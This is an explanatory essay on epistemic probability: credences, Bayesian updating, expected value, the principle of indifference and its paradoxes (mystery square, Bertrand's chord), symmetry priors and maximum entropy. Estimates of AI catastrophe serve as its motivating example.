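# Assigning probabilities with little knowledge: the principle of indifference, estimates of AI catastrophe and Pascal's mugging

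## Degrees of belief and expected value

Assigning probabilities with little knowledge means putting a number on an outcome that has no track record and that no accepted theory predicts. The problem arises in epistemology, statistics and decision theory. People have tried splitting belief evenly among the alternatives, extrapolating from a run of failures, multiplying guesses about a chain of steps, and polling people who have thought about the question. A weakness of all these methods is that the same possibilities can usually be divided in more than one way, and the probability often changes with the division.

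The most discussed current case is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Researchers, policymakers and industry leaders regularly put percentages on that outcome, although nothing like it has happened before. Such a percentage matters most when someone multiplies it by a very large payoff. A tiny probability of a vast gain or loss can then outweigh every ordinary consideration. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

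### Credence, chance and frequency

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a train will arrive on time has a credence of 0.8 in that claim. A colleague who has just heard about a signal failure may have a credence of 0.2. Neither has made a mistake, because they have different information.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the philosopher Alan Hájek distinguishes degrees of confidence from physical chances. A physical chance is a property of a system in the world and does not depend on what anyone thinks. For example, a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year.

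An observed frequency is the proportion of recorded trials that had a given outcome. If a die has come up six 180 times in 1,000 rolls, the observed frequency of sixes is 0.18, even if the chance of a six is exactly one in six. The physicist Andrew Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, follows an older usage in which the chance of an event is the frequency it would approach if the trials went on forever. Nobody observes that limit, so people infer the chance from a finite record. Someone who knows the chance of an event, and nothing else that bears on it, should adopt that chance as their credence.

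For most questions, no such chance is available. Anyone can check a temperature forecast against a thermometer, but no instrument can measure whether a 70% probability of rain was right, because it either rains or does not. The statistician David Spiegelhalter (2024), in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, concludes that outside a few settings, such as roulette wheels, gas molecules and genetic inheritance, a probability is a judgment and does not estimate any true underlying quantity. Probabilities of AI catastrophe are clearly such judgments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines "P(doom)", the common shorthand for them, as a subjective probability and notes that there is no standard method for calculating it.

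### Partitions

A partition divides the possibilities into alternatives, exactly one of which is true. For a single roll of a die, the six faces form a partition. So do "even" and "odd", and so do "six" and "anything else". "Even" and "greater than three" do not form a partition, because a four is both and a one is neither.

Credences over a partition must sum to one. The usual argument is that someone whose credences don't sum to one would accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and so will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so the person spends $105 to receive $100 whether or not the claim is true. Credences that sum to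 less than one also lead to a certain loss. Someone with credences of 0.60 and 0.30 who sells the same two bets for $60 and $30 collects $90 and then owes $100.

A person who hates gambling might refuse all these bets, so the argument does not apply to everyone. Some philosophers therefore argue from accuracy, which involves no bets. They measure each credence's error as the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation have a total error of 0.1525 if the claim is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to one, have a lower total error in both cases, at 0.15125 and 1.05125.

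The rule constrains the sum of the credences but not how that sum is divided among the outcomes. A credence of one sixth in each face of a die satisfies it, and so does a credence of 0.9 in a six and 0.02 in each other face.

It also assumes that someone can list the alternatives. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for advanced AI, starts from the economist Frank Knight's description of cases in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. The paper argues that for advanced AI even the list is incomplete, because nobody can conceive of every relevant event. Adding "something else" to the list formally makes it a partition, but gives little help in deciding how much credence that entry should get.

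### Randomness and ignorance

Suppose someone is holding a die they have not examined, which may be ordinary or may have a six on every face. They don't know which numbers are on the faces, but they could find out by looking. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. If the die is ordinary, they also don't know how it will land, because the roll is random. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty.

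Uncertainty about a chance event can become uncertainty due to ignorance without any change in the probability. Spiegelhalter asks an audience for the probability that a coin will land heads, and they say "50–50". He then flips the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks again. People hesitate and then repeat "50–50", although the coin has landed and only their ignorance remains. He sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show that even their first answer depended on trusting him.

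The boundary between randomness and ignorance is less firm than it looks. With enough microscopic detail about the throw, a physicist could in principle predict how a die will land. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) therefore treats the roll as random only relative to a coarser model that leaves out that detail. Fowlie's own example is a computer program that prints either 1 or 0. It may be computing the 10,000th binary digit of pi, which has only one possible value, or drawing on random noise. Someone who cannot see the code is uncertain in either case and can express that uncertainty as a probability.

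The blogger Scott Alexander (2024) makes the same point with coins in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. The right credence in heads is 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for an unidentified process whose two outcomes someone has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". In his view, the figure describes how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

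That is right, but the two credences respond differently to new evidence. Ten heads in a row should leave the credence for the known fair coin unchanged and move the credence for the mystery process a long way. Even the offer of a bet can be evidence. Isaac King, in *understanding subjective probabilities*, imagines a person who hides a coin under a cup and offers generous odds on heads. The offer should lower the credence in heads from 50%, because the person may have looked at the coin.

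### Revising a prior

A prior is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, gives the credence that should replace it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of one credence to another. For two rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(E given A) / P(E given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

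The left-hand side is the posterior odds and the last ratio is the prior odds. The middle ratio, the Bayes factor, measures how much more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is true.

A drawer holds nine ordinary dice and one trick die with a six on every face. Someone draws a die without looking at it and rolls a six. The prior odds on the trick die were 1 to 9. A trick die always shows a six and an ordinary die shows one a sixth of the time, so the Bayes factor is 6. The posterior odds are therefore 6 to 9, which is a credence of 6/15, or 40%. Counting cases gives the same result. In 60 such draws, the expected count is 6 trick dice, all showing six, and 54 ordinary dice, of which 9 show six, so 6 of the 15 sixes come from trick dice. A second six from the same die raises the odds to 36 to 9, which is a credence of 80%.

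In the same example, not knowing which die is being rolled makes the credence in a six change with evidence. Before the first roll, it was 25%, the sum of one tenth (the trick die) and nine tenths of one sixth (an ordinary die). After one six, the credence that the next roll will also be a six is 50%. If the die were known to be ordinary, the credence would have stayed at one in six.

Here the prior came from counting the dice in the drawer. If a stranger on a train produced the die instead, there would be nothing to count, and three passengers might reasonably start from three different priors.

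| Prior credence in the trick die | After 1 six | After 3 sixes | After 10 sixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 86% | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 40% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 18% | over 99.99% |

After ten sixes, the passengers practically agree. After one, the most trusting and the most suspicious differ by a factor of more than 100, though they saw the same roll and applied Bayes's rule correctly. The rule determines how to update a prior, but it doesn't determine what the first prior should be. That choice largely decides the answer when evidence is scarce, but hardly matters when evidence is plentiful, provided that nobody started with a probability of exactly zero.

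Priors can also affect the Bayes factor. Fowlie compares two laws for the height of a falling object, one of which has an extra term that grows with the cube of time. The size of that term is unknown, so it needs a prior. With a broad prior, a bell curve 50 metres per second cubed wide, four measurements favour the simpler law by a factor of about 120. With a prior far narrower than 1 metre per second cubed, the same kind of comparison favours neither law. This is because the more complicated law predicts a wide range of heights under the broad prior, most of them wrong, but almost the same heights as the simpler law under the narrow prior.

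Philosophers call the question of which priors are reasonable the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians want a further rule that keeps out bias. The oldest candidate is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to alternatives that one's evidence supports equally.

### Expected value

Degrees of belief guide action through expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The outcomes must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will occur. An outcome missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, however much it matters.

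If a house worth $200,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, the expected loss, ignoring smaller fires, is $200,000 × 0.001, or $200 a year. An insurer that charges $300 a year for full cover therefore expects to make $100 on each policy. Across 10,000 such houses, it collects $3 million and expects to pay $2 million for ten fires.

The householder loses $100 on average by buying the policy, but buying it can still be sensible because a dollar is worth more to a person who has less money. Decision theorists allow for this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for the person. Suppose the householder owns $250,000 in all, including the house, and each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, so that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. Their expected utility is then higher with the policy than without it at any price up to about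 $402, so the policy is a good purchase at $300.

This calculation depends on the estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of fire. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the most the householder should pay would drop to about $40, and the same policy would be a bad purchase. Insurers can estimate this chance from records of past fires. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast this with estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their example, car insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they count as similar, which is accurate enough for their business. There is no comparable set of past events for extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts mostly reflect forecasters' priors. They conclude that governments should not base policy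 on these numbers, because officials must justify the burdens they impose on the public and a guess is not sufficient justification.

Alexander replies that people know more about the question than they admit. Most technologies do not destroy the world, which argues for a low prior, but AI is more likely to do so than the average technology, which argues for a higher one. A percentage conveys the resulting estimate better than "fairly unlikely" does. This is a good defence of stating the number. It does less to show that the number deserves trust, because the forecasting successes Alexander cites come from questions whose answers became known, so the forecasts could be scored.

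### Acting without a number

A householder who insists that nobody can know the risk of fire still has to decide whether to buy the $300 policy. Counting money alone, it is worth buying only if the chance of fire is above $300 / $200,000, or 0.15%. Someone who declines it because they think the probability is unknowable is as exposed as someone who declines it because they think the probability is under 0.15%. King describes a common mistake in arguments about risk, in which a speaker objects that nobody can know the risk is 20% and then proceeds as though it were zero. The opposite mistake is to treat the lack of a reliable number as a reason to pay for any precaution.

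Buying at $300 shows at most that the householder places the risk on one side of a threshold, not that they have a precise credence. The mathematician Frank Ramsey and later the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain consistency conditions, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with definite probabilities. In Savage's version, only one set of probabilities fits. Whether a reasonable person must meet those conditions is disputed. As Hájek notes, someone may refuse to bet on a claim at any price, or may be willing to buy a bet only at a low price and sell it only at a much higher one. Some philosophers take such a gap between prices as a sign of imprecise credence, a state of belief better represented by a range of probabilities than by a single figure.

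## Splitting belief evenly among alternatives

The principle of indifference supplies a prior when there is nothing to count and no record to consult. The philosopher Roger White, who defends it in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), states it as a conditional. Write A ≈ B when a person's evidence supports A and B equally, and P(A) for the person's credence in A. Then:

If A ≈ B, then P(A) = P(B)

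If the evidence supports all n alternatives in a partition equally, the credences in them must be equal and sum to one, so each is 1/n. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one of five people took a key, and the evidence points to none of them more than the others. The detective's credence in each person's guilt should be 1/5.

This form of the principle does not specify when evidence supports two alternatives equally. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* contrasts it with a stronger principle, under which someone with no evidence must treat every possibility they recognise as having equal support. White and the economist John Maynard Keynes advocate the weaker principle, while the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues for the stronger one. The stronger principle would be more useful for a question nobody understands, because it requires only a list of possibilities, but it is much harder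 to defend.

### From equal cases to a principle

The idea is nearly as old as probability theory. Gottfried Leibniz wrote in 1678 that equally possible cases have the same probability, and he thought metaphysics could prove it, according to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in *Indifference*. Pierre-Simon Laplace later made equal cases the basis of the whole theory in *Essay on probabilities*. He called cases equally possible when people are "equally undecided" about them, and he defined an event's probability as the number of cases that favour it divided by the total number of cases.

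For two throws of a coin, Laplace listed four cases: heads twice, heads then tails, tails then heads, and tails twice. Three of them include a head, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4. Jean d'Alembert, an older French mathematician, had listed only three cases, reasoning that a head on the first throw makes a second unnecessary, and arrived at 2/3. Laplace called judging how possible each case is "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance".

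Eighteenth-century scientists applied the method to the solar system as well as to coins. The orbits of the six planets then known all lie within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator. Daniel Bernoulli reasoned that each orbit could have had any tilt up to 90 degrees, so its chance of falling in that range was 1 in 12. For all six, the chance was 1 in 12⁶, or about 1 in 3 million. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, instead measured the tilts of five orbits relative to the sixth and allowed tilts of up to 180 degrees, which gave 1 in 24⁵, or about 1 in 8 million. Both men concluded that the orbits had a common cause, but their figures differ by a factor of almost three.

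*The Principle of Indifference*, a short history of the idea, notes that Laplace never stated the rule as a separate principle. The physiologist Johannes von Kries did so in 1886 and called it the principle of insufficient reason. Keynes gave it its present name in 1921 and raised many objections to it.

Keynes argued that nobody can apply the rule without first judging which differences are relevant. Someone drawing from an urn of black and white balls assumes that a ball's colour doesn't affect its chance of being drawn. That assumption is wrong if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin and the person is using a magnet.

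### Arguments for equal credence

The principle is hard to fault in textbook cases. Someone who draws a card from a well-shuffled pack should have a credence of 1/52 that it is the queen of hearts. But these cases are weak evidence for the principle, because people also know a lot about how cards, coins and dice behave. A sceptic can accept the answer but argue that this knowledge justifies it, rather than the principle.

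In a less obvious case, from Buffon, someone drops a needle on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If every angle of the needle and every distance from its point to the nearest line are equally likely, the probability that the needle crosses a line is 1/π, or about 32%. Van Fraassen reports that experiments have agreed very well with this figure. He also shows that the principle lets us assume that every distance the needle could extend towards the line is equally likely, instead of every angle. The probability is then 25%, which the experiments count against.

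A more general argument is that unequal credences need a reason. If the detective admits that the evidence against the cook and the gardener is equally strong, nothing justifies being more confident that the cook took the key. This seems right, but Keynes noticed that the argument assumes any two probabilities can be compared. If some cannot, the lack of a reason to rank one above the other does not make them equal. A person might then decline to adopt a precise credence, an option that White also opposes.

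White's most ambitious argument derives the principle from a rule that many of its critics accept. If someone knows that 30% of the tickets in a box win, and has no other evidence about a particular ticket, their credence that it wins should be 0.3. White applies the same rule to propositions:

1. Take a partition of n alternatives that the evidence supports equally.
2. Exactly one of them is true, so the frequency of truths on the list is 1/n.
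3. The person has no further evidence about which one it is.
4. By the frequency rule, the person's credence in each alternative should be 1/n.

The proof works if the frequency rule covers lists of propositions as well as boxes of tickets, but a critic has good grounds for denying that it does. Somebody had to discover the proportion of winning tickets in the box, whereas the definition of a partition guarantees that one alternative in n is true, and anyone can change n by listing the alternatives differently. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also argues that White's defence fails. James Hawthorne, Jürgen Landes, Christian Wallmann and Jon Williamson make the related claim that anyone who matches credences to known chances is already committed to the principle of indifference. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) disputes this claim.

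### Limiting the worst case

In *Justifying the Principle of Indifference*, Williamson (2018) argues from the consequences of holding a belief. He considers a person who does not know which decisions they will face or what the true chances are, and who wants to keep their expected loss low even if the chances turn out to be the worst ones for them.

Williamson assumes that full confidence in a truth incurs no loss, that the loss increases as credence in the truth falls, that the loss on a claim depends only on the credence in that claim, and that losses on independent matters add up. Together, these assumptions imply that the loss is proportional to the negative logarithm of the credence in whatever turns out to be true.

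With two possibilities, and a loss equal to the negative natural logarithm of the credence in the true one, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.69 whichever is true. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.11 if the favoured possibility is true and 2.30 if it is false. Someone who knows nothing about the chances cannot rule out that the less favoured possibility is certain to occur. Equal credences therefore have the smallest worst-case loss, and this holds for any finite number of possibilities.

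Pettigrew uses a similar argument with accuracy in place of loss, and favours squared error as the measure. A credence of 0.5 in a claim has a squared error of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. A credence of 0.9 has an error of 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. The largest possible error is therefore smaller with a credence of 0.5.

Always stating 0.5 guards against the worst case, but it can increase the average error. Among claims of which 90% turn out to be true, its average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for always stating 0.9. Guarding against the worst case makes sense for a person who has no idea which way the evidence leans, but anyone with even a rough idea would be discarding information.

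Williamson defends a version of the principle on which a person should have equal credences whenever the evidence allows it, even if the evidence does not treat the possibilities alike. This can discard quite a lot of information. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and someone knows only that the chance of the first is at least 0.3. Equal credences are compatible with that, so under this rule the person should have a credence of 1/3 in the first outcome, although its chance could be anything up to 1.

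Williamson does not think that evidence alone requires equal credences. In one of his examples, a patient knows that she has a 70% chance of having a certain genetic profile and, if she has it, an 80% chance of surviving her cancer. She knows nothing about her chance of survival without it. Her overall chance of survival is therefore between 56% (0.7 × 0.8) and 86% (0.56 + 0.3). Splitting her belief evenly between surviving and dying without the profile gives 71%.

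Any figure from 56% to 86% fits this evidence equally well. The patient has a practical reason to believe a figure near 86% if confidence improves her prospects. Williamson suggests that her doctor might have a practical reason to stay close to 71%, because other figures risk a greater loss. He therefore defends the principle of indifference as a way to avoid loss, and rejects the claim that the evidence favours equal credences. On this view, a probability of 1/n reflects caution in the absence of evidence, and it is a mistake to read it as information about the world.

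Worst-case reasoning also depends on how the possibilities are listed. Suppose someone about to roll a die wants to keep their largest possible squared error as small as they can. If the alternatives are "six" and "not six", the best credence in a six is 0.5. If the alternatives are the six faces and the errors on all six are added up, the best credence in a six is 1/6. Equal credences then give a total error of 0.83 whichever face comes up, while a credence of 0.5 in a six and 0.1 in each other face gives 1.10 whenever the die does not show a six. Williamson avoids this ambiguity by starting from the finest possibilities that a person can express, which he assumes are finite in number. Two people with the same evidence but different vocabularies can still reach different answers.

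Starting from the finest possibilities causes another difficulty. *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) objects that Pettigrew's version of the principle makes it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose someone is going to throw an unfamiliar drawing pin ten times, and each throw can land point up or point down. The principle gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a credence of 1/1,024. After nine throws that all land point up, only two sequences remain, one ending in "up" and one in "down". These started with equal credences, so the credence that the tenth throw will land point up is still 1/2, as it was before the first throw. Anyone who thinks the nine results should change that credence must give some sequences a higher prior than others.

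### It happens or it doesn't

Two alternatives don't have equal support just because there are two of them. The crudest use of the principle of indifference assumes they do, dividing every question into two answers and giving each a probability of 50%. For example, the probability of rain tomorrow would be 50% because either it will rain or it won't.

Applied consistently, this reasoning gives every claim a probability of 50%, which is impossible. Keynes's example is a book of unknown colour. It is either red or not red, so the probability that it is red is 1/2. The same argument gives a probability of 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue. The book can be only one of these colours, but their probabilities add up to 1.5. In the rain example, if "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will rain tomorrow for more than an hour" both have a probability of 50%, any rain tomorrow is certain to last more than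 an hour.

More careful divisions can also conflict. Suppose a person knows nothing about the size or population of any country, and wonders where a stranger lives. The stranger seems equally likely to live in France, Great Britain or Ireland. The stranger also seems as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But the British Isles consist of Great Britain and Ireland, so by the first judgment the stranger is twice as likely to live there as in France.

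To fix this, Keynes restricted the principle to alternatives that cannot be divided into further alternatives of the same kind. "Not red" fails this test because it covers black, blue and every other colour. "The British Isles" fails if Great Britain and Ireland are also on the list. The six results of rolling a die pass because none of them can be divided this way, but "not six" fails because it covers five results.

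The restriction also settles a puzzle about unknown mixtures. A bag holds two balls, each of which is black or white, and someone draws one and finds that it is black. There are two ways to work out the probability that the other ball is black too:

- If all four combinations of colours for the two balls are equally likely, the probability is 1/2.
- If having no black balls, one black ball or two black balls are equally likely, the probability is 2/3.

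Keynes accepted only 1/2, because "one black ball" can arise in two ways and so is divisible. His answer is reasonable if someone chose each ball by tossing a fair coin. But if the balls came from a factory that may make mostly one colour, the first ball is evidence about the second. Anyone who still answers 1/2 ignores that evidence, and so fails to learn in the same way as in the case of the drawing pin.

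Keynes's restriction has another drawback when a quantity can take any value in a range. Every range contains smaller ranges, so no alternatives are indivisible. In these cases, Keynes avoids contradictions mainly by giving no answer.

### Squares, cubes and chords

The standard example of this difficulty is the mystery square. A square is at most two feet wide, and nobody knows anything else about its size. How likely is it to be less than one foot wide?

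A square is between zero and two feet wide. Its width is either below one foot or above it. These ranges are equally long and nothing favours either, so the probability that the square is less than one foot wide is 1/2. But its area is between zero and four square feet, which can be divided into four equal ranges, and nothing favours any of those either. The square is less than one foot wide exactly when its area is less than one square foot, so by the same reasoning the probability is 1/4.

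The two answers differ by a larger factor for smaller squares. Spreading belief evenly over widths gives a probability of 1 in 20 that the square is less than a tenth of a foot wide, while spreading it evenly over areas gives 1 in 400. The seemingly harmless choice between width and area can therefore change a small probability by a factor of 20.

In van Fraassen's example, the principle of indifference gives three different probabilities for the same event, based on the same information. A factory makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 centimetres long. The probability that a cube's edge is under 1 centimetre is 1/2 if belief is spread evenly over the possible edge lengths. It is 1/4 if belief is spread evenly over the possible face areas, which go up to 4 square centimetres, and 1/8 if it is spread evenly over the possible volumes, which go up to 8 cubic centimetres.

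In these examples, length might seem the natural quantity, with the others merely derived from it. In the late nineteenth century, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand devised a problem in which no quantity seems more natural than the others. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circumference. Someone then randomly draws a chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circumference. How likely is this chord to be longer than one of the triangle's sides?

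If the circle has radius 1, each side of the triangle is √3 long. A chord whose midpoint is a distance d from the centre is 2√(1 − d²) long, so it is longer than the side exactly when d is less than 1/2.

One way to choose a chord is to fix one end and pick the other at random on the circumference. With one corner of the triangle at the fixed end, the three corners divide the circumference into equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side exactly when its other end falls on the arc opposite the fixed end, so the probability is 1/3.

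Alternatively, we can pick a direction for the chord and then choose its distance from the centre at random. The distance can be anything from 0 to 1, and the chord is long enough if the distance is less than 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.

A third method is to pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The midpoint must fall inside a smaller circle with half the radius. That smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

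| What is equally likely | Where the chord is long enough | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every position of the other end on the circumference | The opposite arc | 1/3 |
| Every distance from the centre | Distances below half the radius | 1/2 |
| Every position of the midpoint inside the circle | The inner circle with half the radius | 1/4 |

People often respond that such questions have no answer until someone specifies which quantity to treat evenly. Van Fraassen argues that this response abandons the principle, which was meant to supply a probability when the problem did not include one. The physicist E. T. Jaynes and others have instead tried to find further symmetries that single out one answer.

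### White's reply

White argues that the principle is not to blame for these contradictions. In the mystery square, let W1 be the claim that the width is under one foot, and W2 the claim that it is between one and two feet. Let A1, A2, A3 and A4 be the claims that the area lies in the first, second, third and fourth square foot. The argument makes no mention of credences:

1. The evidence supports W1 and W2 equally.
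2. The evidence supports A1, A2, A3 and A4 equally.
3. W1 is true exactly when A1 is true, and W2 is true exactly when one of A2, A3 and A4 is true. Evidence supports two claims equally if the person knows that they are equivalent.
4. From 1 and 3, the evidence supports A1 and "A2 or A3 or A4" equally.
5. From 2 and 4, the evidence supports A2 and "A2 or A3 or A4" equally.
6. But the evidence supports "A2 or A3 or A4" more than A2 alone, because A3 and A4 are real possibilities.

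Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so the claims of equal support in steps 1 and 2 cannot both be true. The argument does not use the principle of indifference. The principle requires equal credences when support is equal, and someone who applies it here is relying on at least one false judgment of equal support. The principle is not at fault for that, just as a rule that people of the same height should get the same size of coat is not at fault if two tape measures give different readings.

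This is a good defence of the principle as a conditional, provided that equal support is transitive. Step 5 assumes that if A2 has the same support as A1, and A1 has the same support as the longer claim, then A2 has the same support as the longer claim. But White counts two claims as equally supported when the evidence supports neither more than the other, and that relation may not be transitive.

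Consider three claims about the next ten years: that a probe will find microbes on Mars, that someone will find a lost play by Sophocles, and that someone will find a lost play by Sophocles or Aeschylus. A person may see no reason to favour the Mars claim over either claim about plays, or either of those over the Mars claim. Yet the third claim clearly has more support than the second. If the lack of a reason to favour either of two claims counted as equal support, the principle would wrongly require the same credence in all three.

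White could reply that the Mars claim cannot have the same support as both of the others. That protects the principle, but it means a person cannot establish equal support simply by failing to think of a difference. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2008) rejects step 6 instead. He holds that complete ignorance gives a claim and each of its parts the same degree of belief, and that such a state is therefore not a probability distribution.

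Even if White is right, his reply does not give a probability for the mystery square, because the square's description does not determine whether support is equal for widths, for areas or for neither. The contradiction also counts against the stronger principle, which says that without evidence, every possibility a person recognises has equal support. People can recognise both widths and areas as possibilities, so the stronger principle justifies both step 1 and step 2. Its defenders can limit it to a chosen list of the most specific possibilities, but they must then justify that list.

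The weaker principle can still be used where people have good reason to think the alternatives are alike. For example, the detective may have checked that all five suspects had the same access to the key, the same motive and no alibi. A person who knows nothing about a quantity has made no such check. Statisticians face this problem whenever they choose a default prior, which is meant for cases without real prior information. Ryan Martin notes in *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) that statisticians still do not generally agree on which default priors are right, if any are.

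## Choosing which alternatives to treat as equal

Anyone who applies the principle of indifference to an unfamiliar quantity has to choose how to divide the possibilities into equally probable alternatives. Mathematicians, physicists and philosophers have proposed several rules for making that choice. Ideally, a rule would lead everyone with the same information to the same answer, however little they knew. But most of the rules give a definite answer only when someone knows or assumes something about how the outcome comes about.

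### Symmetry

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) argues that people should be indifferent between problems, not between events. Someone who has the same information in two problems should assign the same probabilities in both. For example, the probability of a poker hand should not depend on the order of the pack before the shuffle, because that order is not part of the problem statement.

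He treats Bertrand's chord in the same way. He imagines someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor, where each straw that crosses the circle marks out a chord. The problem doesn't specify the direction an observer faces, the size of the circle or its exact position, so any definite answer must stay the same when any of these changes.

1. Rotation: the probability that a chord's midpoint falls near a given spot can depend only on how far the spot is from the centre. All three of Bertrand's methods satisfy this.
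2. Rescaling: a smaller circle with the same centre must show the same pattern of chords, relative to its size. For a circle of radius 1, it follows that the midpoint lies within a distance d of the centre with probability d^q, where q is some positive number. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when its midpoint is within 1/2 of the centre, so the answer is (1/2)^q. Bertrand's answers of 1/2 (q = 1) and 1/4 (q = 2) survive, but the method that gave 1/3 produces a different pattern and drops out.
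3. Shifting: a straw that crosses two overlapping circles has a different midpoint in each. Both circles show the same pattern only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle. The lengths of the resulting 128 chords closely matched the prediction. Jaynes explains that any other pattern would differ from one circle to the next, and that a person who cannot be sure of hitting a circle lacks the skill to produce such differences.

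Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, objects that the same three symmetries can also yield 1/3 and 1/4. The result depends on what stays in place when the circle moves. Jaynes keeps the straws in place. Suppose instead that someone throws darts at the floor without aiming and, for each dart that lands in the circle, draws the chord with its midpoint there. The darts spread evenly over the floor, so the midpoints do too within any circle, whatever its orientation, size or position. The probability of a long chord is then 1/4.

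Drory concludes that Jaynes's calculation is a mathematical description of throwing straws, and that the experiment therefore cannot confirm 1/2 as the answer to Bertrand's vaguer question. This seems right. Jaynes did usefully show that a person who knows the straws are thrown without skill can predict the result without any trials, but that prediction relies on knowledge of how the straws are thrown.

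Jaynes himself doubted that the method always works. In one problem, a mixture of wine and water is known to be at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. Spreading belief evenly over the share of wine gives 1/2, but spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. Jaynes suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could satisfy all the symmetries. Questions that nobody understands are likely to leave too much unspecified as well.

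### Scale invariance

Symmetry also suggests a general prior for a positive quantity of unknown size. Switching from feet to metres multiplies every length by the same number, so someone who has no idea how long a thing is should have a prior of the same form in either unit. The only density with this property is proportional to 1/x. It is called a log-uniform prior because it spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of the quantity. Ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio get the same probability, so a length is as likely to be between 1 and 2 feet as between 2 and 4.

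This prior removes the conflict between width and area because squaring a number doubles its logarithm. Suppose a square is between 1/4 and 2 feet wide. That range covers three doublings, two of them below one foot, so the probability that the square is under one foot wide is 2/3. Its area is between 1/16 and 4 square feet, which covers six doublings, four of them below one square foot, so the probability is again 2/3. For the same reason, the prior gives consistent probabilities for the edge lengths, face areas and volumes of van Fraassen's cubes, if the cubes have a minimum size.

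However, the answer now depends heavily on the limits. If the square is at least 1/2 foot wide, the probability that it is under one foot wide falls to 1/2. If the lower limit is 1/1,024 of a foot, about a hundredth of an inch, the probability rises to 10/11. The rule gives no answer for the original mystery square, the case that prompted it, because that square had no lower limit above zero. Its width could fall in any of infinitely many ranges, each half the size of the one before, and giving them all the same positive probability would make the total infinite.

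The agreement also holds only for quantities related by multiplication or powers. Suppose a carpenter cut one side of the square from a strip 2¼ feet long. The leftover piece, like the side, is between ¼ and 2 feet long. The side is under one foot exactly when the leftover piece is over 1¼ feet, and a log-uniform prior for the leftover piece gives that a probability of only 23%.

A log-uniform prior is most reasonable for a quantity that grows or shrinks in proportion to its size, such as a person's wealth or a city's population. It is less reasonable for a quantity that grows by equal amounts. Deciding which applies requires some idea of what produced the quantity.

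### Maximum entropy

Sometimes a person knows one fact about a distribution, such as its average, and nothing else. The principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes also championed, is meant for this situation. The entropy of the probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

The entropy of a probability distribution is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its largest value, ln n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. The principle of maximum entropy selects the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit the known facts. If the only known fact is the list of outcomes, each gets probability 1/n, as under the principle of indifference.

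The standard example is a die whose rolls average 4.5, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Maximising the entropy makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face numbered one lower:

| Face | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% |
| 2 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 11.4% |
| 4 | 16.5% |
| 5 | 24.0% |
| 6 | 34.7% |

This distribution has an entropy of 1.61, compared with 1.79 for a fair die. A trick die with three fours and three fives also averages 4.5, but its entropy is only 0.69. The case for the principle is that someone who knows only the average has no grounds for ruling out one, two, three and six, which the trick die can never roll.

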